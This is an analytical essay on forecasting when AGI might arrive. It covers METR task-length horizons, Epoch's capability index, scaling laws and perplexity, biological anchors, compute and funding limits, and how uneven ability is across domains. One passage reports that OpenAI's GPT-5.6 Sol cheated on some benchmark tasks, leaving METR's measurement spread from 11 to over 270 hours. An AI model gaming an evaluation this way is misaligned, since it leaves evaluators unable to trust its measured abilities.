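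A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length often succeeds every time on some of them and fails every time on others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across all models and tasks, a model's repeated runs on the same task all had the same outcome 83% of the time. The horizon therefore depends more on which tasks a model can do than on luck in individual attempts.

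### From seven months to four

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months across models released between 2019 and early 2025. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. The paper argued that even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, in under a decade AI agents would be doing many software tasks that take people days or weeks. A tenfold error would shift the forecast by 3.3 doublings, or about two years at that pace.

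In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, with more tasks and more than twice as many long ones. The doubling time over the whole period was still close to seven months, at 196 days. It was 131 days since 2023 and only 89 days since 2024.

Part of that speed-up came from the choice of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimate for an early version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and those long tasks matter most for measuring the newest models.

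If these weaknesses made every horizon too high by the same factor, correcting them would shift the whole trend line but leave its slope unchanged. A pseudonymous LessWrong writer, ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time could be shorter than estimated.

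Another problem, which Nguyen and Fithian found, is that equal jumps on the chart don't always mean equal progress. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why tasks longer than those METR has tested should follow the same pattern.

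### The latest figures

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of five to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To make an estimate, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest ones. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above that. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

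The next measurement, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was worse because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the three results that METR published in June, none of which METR considered robust. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on tests related to automating AI research. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR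 asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful.

### How long until a work month?

A common reference point is a task that takes a person a month of full-time work, or 167 hours. A horizon of *h* hours must double log₂(167/*h*) times to reach that length, which is 3.4 times for a 16-hour horizon. The table uses Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon was about four hours, and counts from May 2026.

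| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, at 50% success | 3.4 | 13.5 months (June 2027) | 24 months (spring 2028) |
| 4 hours, at 80% success | 5.4 | 21.5 months (early 2028) | 38 months (mid-2029) |

The four dates span only two years, although they rest on quite different assumptions. This is typical of exponential trends, because even a large error in the starting point shifts the date by only a few doubling times. In the extreme case of GPT-5.6 Sol, AI passed the mark of tasks that take a work month last June if the model's cheating counts as success, but will reach it in the autumn of 2027 at the faster pace if the cheating counts as failure.

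### Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, offers a second trend to extrapolate. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Like METR's analysis, it draws on item-response theory, the statistical method behind standardised exams, which jointly estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates. The ECI doesn't require data on how long tasks take humans, so it can include far more kinds of test. Its drawback is that a score has no everyday meaning, unlike a task length such as four hours.

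Epoch puts progress on its index at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Among the models METR tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five-point increase. At that ratio, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year would mean a doubling every 3.7 months.

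These figures agree well with METR's trend since 2023, but partly because the five-point rule comes from METR's own results. The essay *METR Time Horizons* offers better evidence, noting that ECI growth also roughly doubled in early 2024. This makes it less likely that the speed-up in METR's chart resulted from its choice of coding tasks. Both measures still rely on tests with clear answers.

### Whether the trend will continue

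Forecasting a date for AGI from the trend in task length means assuming that the trend will continue, that AI able to complete tasks of a certain length would be AGI, and that success on test tasks carries over to ordinary work. According to *METR Time Horizons*, either AI could max out these benchmarks without being AGI, or the recent pace is temporary, or AGI is on track for the late 2020s.

The essay predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, returning towards seven-month doublings. Much of the progress in 2024 and 2025 came from scaling up reinforcement learning, which could grow very quickly for a while because it started from a small share of computing budgets. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. One commenter thought the 80% horizons had already returned to their earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 in 2025. So far there is little sign of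 the predicted slowdown. Mythos Preview arrived after the essay, and both METR's November results and the ECI figures point to continued fast growth.

Growth could also become faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. There is good reason to expect this eventually, because someone who can run a two-year project can usually run a four-year one, which suggests that later doublings may require few new skills. An AI that could do everything people can do would have no upper limit on its time horizon, but under exponential growth the horizon would always remain finite. AI may also speed up the research that produces its successors.

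Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. AI would then reach a work month in mid-2027, after 12 months instead of the 13.5 it would take if every doubling took four months. That difference is too small to notice in data this noisy. But the shrinking doubling times add up to only 40 months, so by September 2029 the horizon would be longer than any task, while constant four-month doublings would still give a finite horizon.

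The historical data don't settle whether growth is exponential or faster. METR found that an exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which is one kind of faster-than-exponential curve. The doubling time has since shortened, but a single jump in 2024 would produce the same pattern. In August 2025, a commenter in the discussion tdo started took GPT-5's 25-minute 80% horizon as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose faster-than-exponential curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year. Mythos Preview reached four hours the following spring, a few months late. That doesn't prove the curve right, but the forecast was much closer than it had seemed in August.

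### What horizon would count as AGI

No horizon is the obvious threshold for AGI. A work month is a round number, and Marcus points out that software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years. If the right threshold were a work year, AI would need another 3.6 doublings after reaching a work month, which would take 14 months at the faster pace and 25 at the slower one.

The choice of domain matters more than the choice between a one-month and a one-year horizon. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some necessary skill were a thousand times shorter than in software, catching up would take ten doublings, or between three and six years. This assumes that the weak skill improves as fast as the strong one, which is far from certain. Second Thoughts defines AGI as AI that can replace most workers, or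 at least most remote ones. It concluded that the 2025 study provided little evidence about AGI, except that the most aggressive forecasts were probably wrong.

Some forecasters avoid the problem by predicting only when AI will be good enough to speed up AI research, and expecting AGI to follow. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that AI with a six-month horizon would roughly double the pace of research inside companies. No published horizon is near that long. Yet according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models were already improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If that is right, predicting the effects of a given horizon is as hard as predicting when AI will reach it.

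### Whether test tasks resemble real work

METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real jobs. Software can score them, they involve no colleagues or competitors, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so a task that takes a new hire two hours counts as a two-hour task, even though it may take far less time for someone who knows the project. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that because of these flaws, and because METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

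Witkin goes too far, since a measure can be unrealistic and still track something real. But tests closer to real work do give lower results. METR asked software maintainers to review code that recent AI agents had written and that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of it, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*.

Research seems harder still. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gave AI agents research questions written by the researchers behind two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. But giving up on aims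 early and leaving so much of the budget unused are failures of judgement, which might not go away as agents learn to complete longer well-specified tasks.

METR has also tried measuring AI agents' abilities in money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement for the same cost. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, starting from an entry that people had already improved 78 times. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and the highest was not much more than the estimated $2,500 that people spend on each 1% gain in speed.

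### Ramez Naam's critique

The most direct test of the trend is the work that researchers inside AI companies hand to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives success rates for real research tasks, grouped by how long each would take a person. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In OpenAI's earlier report of the same name (September 2026), people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

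*The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam, uses these data to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes a generous adjustment for impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, or six to nine hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshot by a factor of more than 100.

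Naam accepts that exponential growth soon makes up for such gaps. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace. The more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts implied. Google has published figures for only one period, so its data can't establish a trend.

Defenders of the trend have a good answer about the size of the gap. Naam acknowledges that forecasters already expected people who know a project to be up to ten times faster than the strangers METR timed. Kwa and colleagues also allowed for a tenfold error from the start. ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests that the doubling time can be right even when the horizons are wrong. However, none of this explains why the 80% horizon would grow more slowly.

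OpenAI's own percentages offer a possible explanation. If we treat the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and draw METR's kind of curve through the two points for each month, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. That rate is well within METR's range, and the October figure is close to a tenth of Mythos Preview's 16 hours. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, doubling every 19 months. The calculation is crude, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, but it reproduces both the steady trend and the basis for Naam's objection to it.

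The two horizons diverge because the curve became flatter. By October, task length predicted an agent's success less well, probably because the kind of task mattered more. If an agent fails at most serving code, long or short, its success rate falls at every length, and its 80% horizon can be very short even if it does well on other tasks that take hours. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks that also found that the time a human needs is a poor predictor of AI success. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. If they instead gave agents harder work as the models improved, the figures would understate progress.

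If both rates held, AI would complete half of the month-long tasks at OpenAI by the spring of 2029, but would not complete 80% of them until about 2041. The 2041 date is a long extrapolation from four percentages, so one more report from OpenAI could move it by years.

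## Estimating the date from computing power

Models have completed longer tasks as companies have trained them with more compute. Some forecasters therefore predict the growth of compute and estimate the date of AGI from that. They argue that a model's performance improves predictably with training compute, and that some amount of compute would be enough for AGI with today's methods. Better methods reduce that amount every year, while budgets grow and chips improve, so they expect that a company will eventually be able to afford it.

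Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If a company doubles its training compute and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute rises sixfold.

Estimating the date from computing power is attractive because chips and investment are easier to forecast than abilities. Sarma and colleagues consider compute trends one of the few inputs with real predictive value. They also want outsiders to stress-test these forecasting models as thoroughly as climate models, because the forecasts increasingly influence investment.

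### Scaling laws

The evidence for the first step comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's errors to its size and training data. The best-known version, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022, is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *N* is the number of adjustable settings in the model and *D* is the amount of training text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *E* is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* by training many smaller models. DeepMind's values for *α* and *β* were 0.34 and 0.28.

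*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss on that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 5% gives 3.0. *L* is the average loss over all the tokens in a test text.

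Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so a company with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. If it chooses well, the removable part of the loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.15. Ten times the compute cuts it by about 30%, and a thousand times cuts it by about 65%. Because the curve is smooth, a company can forecast a large model's loss from small ones before paying to train it.

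The formula does not predict whether the model can do a particular job. A model that is slightly better at predicting the next word of a building inspector's report may or may not be better at deciding which crack matters. To forecast AGI from predicted loss, a forecaster needs to know which abilities come with each level of loss.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published the best evidence so far on that relationship, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It gives the log-perplexity (another name for loss) of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured this before reinforcement learning, using code from its own software that it had kept out of the training data. The middle column below converts each figure into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token.

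| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Not yet reached; Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

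Ten percentage points separate a chatbot from a system that solves problems mathematicians had worked on for years. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level, and he doesn't know what will appear at 0.70. Even a forecaster who knew next year's loss exactly couldn't use it to predict the date of AGI, because nobody knows at what loss AGI would appear.

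Pachocki also lists several weaknesses of the measure. Companies use different test data, the score doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The floor, *E*, is also unknown. As models approach it, the loss will fall more slowly, but each small reduction may bring a larger gain in ability.

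The loss has recently fallen much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found a decline of 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year since then. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the old rate and five months at the new one.

Which rate to extrapolate depends on why the rate changed. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI doing the research. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, and that it fixed the problem and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this view, the new rate wouldn't last, because such a catch-up could happen only once. The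 shape of the curve may also be partly an artefact of measurement. This is a concern of the philosopher Toby Ord, which thezvi mentions but doubts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

OpenAI plotted loss against dates, though Raschka would have liked to see it plotted against training compute. Readers therefore can't tell from the figures whether the scaling law held or how much of the decline in loss came from better methods.

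### Kaplan's reply

Pachocki had proposed that companies use loss to set common limits on AI development. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper that introduced scaling laws for language models and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, objects to this proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. His objections also apply to forecasting AGI from loss.

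Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, are awkward for anyone who treats loss as a measure of intelligence:

| Model | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

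From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points while the loss barely changed. If Anthropic's index has the same scale as Epoch's, that gain equals more than a year and a half of progress at Epoch's pace of 14 points a year. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

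In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much open models, which anyone can download, improve without getting better at predicting text. Among reasoning models with equally good text prediction, scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds at the leading companies, but if it does, about half of recent progress doesn't show up in the loss.

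Compute predicts loss well, but ability also depends on reinforcement learning, whose effect a forecaster has to estimate separately. This weakens the first step of the argument, though it doesn't refute the scaling laws, which concern only loss.

Anthropic also revealed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were ahead of all others, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had assumed. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning, though a commenter there added that the very largest models may still have used more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better methods, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (IT之家). Forecasters who assumed larger training runs had therefore attributed to compute progress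 that came from methods.

### Biological anchors

The second step requires an estimate of the compute AGI needs, and the oldest way to get one is from the human brain, the only general intelligence we know. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the number of operations the brain performs each second. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, he used this comparison in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

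Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, became the classic version. It estimated how much compute it would take to train a system like the brain, rather than run one. Cotra forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is not quite the same as AGI. The report used six anchors and gave each a weight.

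| Anchor | Basis for the training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many settings as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
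| Evolution | Everything all animal nervous systems have ever done, about 10⁴¹ operations | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of these would be enough. The lifetime figure multiplies the brain's speed, perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, by the billion seconds it takes a person to reach about 30. The three horizon anchors use scaling laws to estimate how much data a brain-sized network would need. They differ in how long the system has to act before it gets feedback on its performance, since learning from slower feedback takes more computation per example.

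For the third step, the report assumed that the compute a dollar buys would double every two and a half years, and that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years. It also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of the largest economy's output. The median estimate was about 2050.

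In 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate to about 2040. One reason was that AI able to automate AI research might be transformative on its own, which lowers the level of capability required. Another was that training on short tasks had worked better than expected.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, objected in 2021 that brains and computers work so differently that the compute one uses is no guide to what the other needs. Moravec's first date had already proved wrong, and Yudkowsky expected the newer anchors to do no better. GPT-4 has since given his objection some support in the case of the lifetime anchor. It was not AGI, even though outside estimates put its training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times what a brain performs while growing up.

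The anchors' defenders can reply that the report gave this one a weight of only 5% and spread its probability over 17 orders of magnitude. That spread makes the forecast hard to refute, but it also makes growth rates matter more than neuroscience. Under Cotra's assumptions, effective compute grows about 2.5 times a year after 2025, so a requirement 1,000 times larger delays the date by nearly eight years. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as it may have done recently, the delay is less than three years.

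Faster growth has shortened the forecasts of later models built on the same idea. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which added the effect of AI on AI research, first gave 2040. With newer data on compute and methods, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. GATE, a similar model from Epoch, gives 2034.

The AI Futures Project thinks forecasts based on computing power have a surprisingly good record. That is generous to Moravec, since one of his two predicted dates was wrong and the other is still 14 years away. The group no longer bases its estimate of the required computing power on the brain, and instead extrapolates METR's time horizons. This avoids a doubtful comparison with biology, but the group has to guess how long a time horizon is long enough.

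### A thousand times more effective compute

Suppose AGI needs *R* times the effective compute of today's best models. If training compute grows by a factor of *c* each year and the efficiency of methods by a factor of *m*, the wait in years is

*T* = ln *R* / (ln *c* + ln *m*).

If *R* is 1,000 and, from December 2026, compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold a year, AGI arrives in the autumn of 2029. The growth rates are close to Epoch's estimates for recent years, but the value of *R* is invented. Halving the growth of compute means that compute doubles every year instead of every six months.

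| Compute, per year | Methods, per year | Wait | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×4 | ×3 | 2.8 years | Autumn 2029 |
| ×2 | ×3 | 3.9 years | Autumn 2030 |
| ×2 | ×1.7 | 5.6 years | Mid-2032 |
| No growth | ×3 | 6.3 years | Early 2033 |

Halving the growth of compute adds only 13 months to the wait if methods keep improving at the same rate. In the third row, progress in methods also halves, and the wait doubles. Progress in methods could slow along with compute because researchers need compute to test ideas, and because some methods help only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If training runs stopped growing, such gains would stop growing too.

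The disclosure about Claude's training compute affects how much a compute shortage would be expected to delay AGI. If recent progress came from compute growing twofold and methods improving sixfold, the total would still be twelvefold and the first date would be the same. But halving the growth of compute would then delay AGI by only five months. A shortage would matter less if compute has contributed less to progress, unless the better methods came from experiments that relied on compute.

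### What could slow the growth of compute

Electricity is the most obvious physical limit. If 100,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for 100 days, they perform about 9 × 10²⁶ in total. At two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they draw 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. A thousand times as many of the same chips would draw 200 gigawatts, or more than 40% of average US electricity consumption. Chips are becoming more efficient, but not nearly fast enough to improve a thousandfold in a few years.

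In 2024, Epoch looked at power, chip production, data and the time signals take to travel between chips, and concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030. Power was the tightest constraint, followed by chips. A run of that size would use more than 2,000 times as many operations as it took to train most of this year's Claude models. The physical limits would thus allow the example's full factor of 1,000, even without better methods, if someone pays for it.

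Chips and memory are already scarce, which slows growth even for companies with money. An AI chip needs stacks of fast memory beside it, three companies make nearly all of that memory, and new factories take years to build. According to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), a report on a German investor site, Anthropic took a $5 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 because strong demand forced it to buy computing hardware at a premium.

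Money is likely to limit the growth of training compute after 2030. If a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much compute each year, quadrupling training compute annually requires tripling spending. The cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $240 billion in five years and to more than $6 trillion in eight. No company could sustain that spending unless AI had already transformed the economy.

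Investors began to doubt the spending in the autumn of 2026. Shares in chip companies fell steeply in October and November, and Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD each lost about another 8% on 4 December. The trigger that day was a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, about 20% below its target (dpa-AFX, *'WSJ': OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*). OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after earlier hoping for $1.4 trillion.

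Anthropic's shares rose to a record on the same day, so investors had not turned against every AI company. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, twelve times what it was a year earlier. But it lost $23.3 billion in the quarter and has committed to buying about $895 billion of compute. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate and more than eight times the $107 billion it raised by going public in November. Anthropic can pay only if revenue keeps growing very fast or investors keep lending and buying shares.

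A fall in share prices affects training runs with a delay, because companies have already ordered the chips and started building the data centers for the next year or two. If funding stopped now, the growth of compute would probably slow most from about 2028. If AGI requires a thousand times today's effective compute, as in the first row of the table, that would be shortly before it arrives. If it requires a million times, the slowdown would affect more than half of the time until AGI.

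*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill and colleagues, gives the most pessimistic published estimate of such a delay. In their model, progress in methods depends on the growth of compute, as in the third row of the table, so time horizons grow in proportion to compute. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, they estimated that AI would reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. But they assumed that AI could not speed up its own development without more compute.

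The AI Futures Project's model allows for both slower growth in compute and faster research by AI. In December 2025, Eli Lifland used the model, with some adjustments, to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032, and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085 or never.

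## What consistency across tasks means and how it is measured

Loss, task length and the Epoch index each reduce a model to one number, which can't show how much the model's ability varies from task to task. A jagged model is very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder, and consistency across tasks is the opposite of jaggedness. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" in November 2026, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

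People also use "consistency" for three other properties, which have little to do with jaggedness. A system can have any one of the four without the others, as these invented examples show.

| What stays the same | A system with only this kind of consistency |
|---|---|
| Performance in different domains | A chatbot scores about 60% in every school subject. Its answers change with the wording of the question and from one attempt to the next, and it loses the thread of long assignments. |
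| Performance when someone rewords the request | A telephone assistant recognises every way of asking for a restaurant table. It does nothing else, its bookings fail at random, and during long calls it loses details such as the number of guests. |
| The result of repeated attempts | A pocket calculator gives the same answer to the same sum every time. It does only arithmetic, can't take "seven times eight" in words, and builds up rounding errors over a long calculation. |
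| Performance from the start to the end of a long task | A chess program plays its eightieth move as well as its fifth. It plays only chess, rejects moves in unfamiliar notation, and picks its openings at random, so it may beat an opponent one day and lose the next. |

Reliability is how often a system succeeds when it repeats the same task. It is stricter than getting the same result each time, a standard that even a system that always fails would meet.

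### Two systems with the same average

Suppose system A scores 80 in each of five domains, while system B scores 100, 100, 100, 90 and 10. Both average 80. If the scores are success rates and a job needs a success in every domain, A completes the job 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and B only 9% (0.9 × 0.1). The geometric mean, here the fifth root of the product of the scores, reflects this difference, since it is 80 for A and about 62 for B.

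The 33% and 9% success rates assume that failures in different domains are independent. If failures coincided as often as possible, A would still be far ahead, completing 80% of jobs to B's 10%. But if a person always handles the fifth part successfully, B is the better choice, because it completes 90% of jobs and A completes 41%. B also has more to gain from a small improvement. Raising its score in its worst domain from 10 to 20 would double its success rate on the whole job but raise its average score by only two points.

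### Scores by domain

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores two OpenAI models in ten domains taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each domain counts for 10% of the total, and a total of 100% means matching a well-educated adult. The table converts each domain score into a percentage of that domain's maximum.

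| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Average** | **27** | **57** |

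GPT-5 gained 60 points or more in mathematics, reasoning and hearing, but none in speed or either kind of long-term memory. One kind, memory storage, is the ability to learn something new, such as a story or a user's correction, and still have it later. Each scale stops at the level of an educated adult, so the scores show where a model falls short of that level but not where it exceeds it.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every domain the same weight. A system that scored 90% on speed would earn nine points towards AGI even if it could retain nothing between sessions. Reynolds argues that many models are in roughly that position and compensate by taking in a very large amount of text at once or looking things up in an external store.

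A harsher average is one remedy. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages,

*M* = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*)/*n*)^(1/*p*),

where the *s* values are the domain scores and a lower *p* penalises weak domains more. Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary average, *p* near 0 gives the geometric mean, and *p* = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. Fourati averages the results for *p* between −1 and 1. GPT-4 then falls from 27 to 7, and GPT-5 from 58 (Fourati's total is a point higher than the one above) to 24.

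GPT-5's lower figure is largely due to a single zero, its score for memory storage. Strictly, that makes its geometric mean zero too, but Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets 16. Replacing the zero with 1% instead would give about 39, and the geometric mean of the other nine domains is about 58. Fourati also argues that 24 is realistic because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a visual puzzle test. But the two percentages measure different things, so their similarity could easily be a coincidence.

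Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes that a system beat the median person on all ten faculties or, under a much harder standard, reach the 99th percentile on all ten. A system fails if it is weak in a single faculty, so neither standard needs an average or weights. Even the easier standard would exclude most people. If the ten faculties were unrelated, one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is higher, but it must be less than half.

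Percentages show little about how far behind a weak domain is. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares domains by time horizon instead. METR estimated how long people take to complete the tasks in nine existing benchmarks, then calculated horizons from published scores. The 50% horizons for science questions, contest mathematics and programming ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast.

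When two domains' time horizons double at the same rate, the ratio between them stays fixed. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months each, computer use would stay about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving system, however, improved by only about 0.6 doublings a year, so its gap with a domain that doubled every four months would grow fivefold each year. How much such gaps delay AGI depends on which domains AGI must cover.

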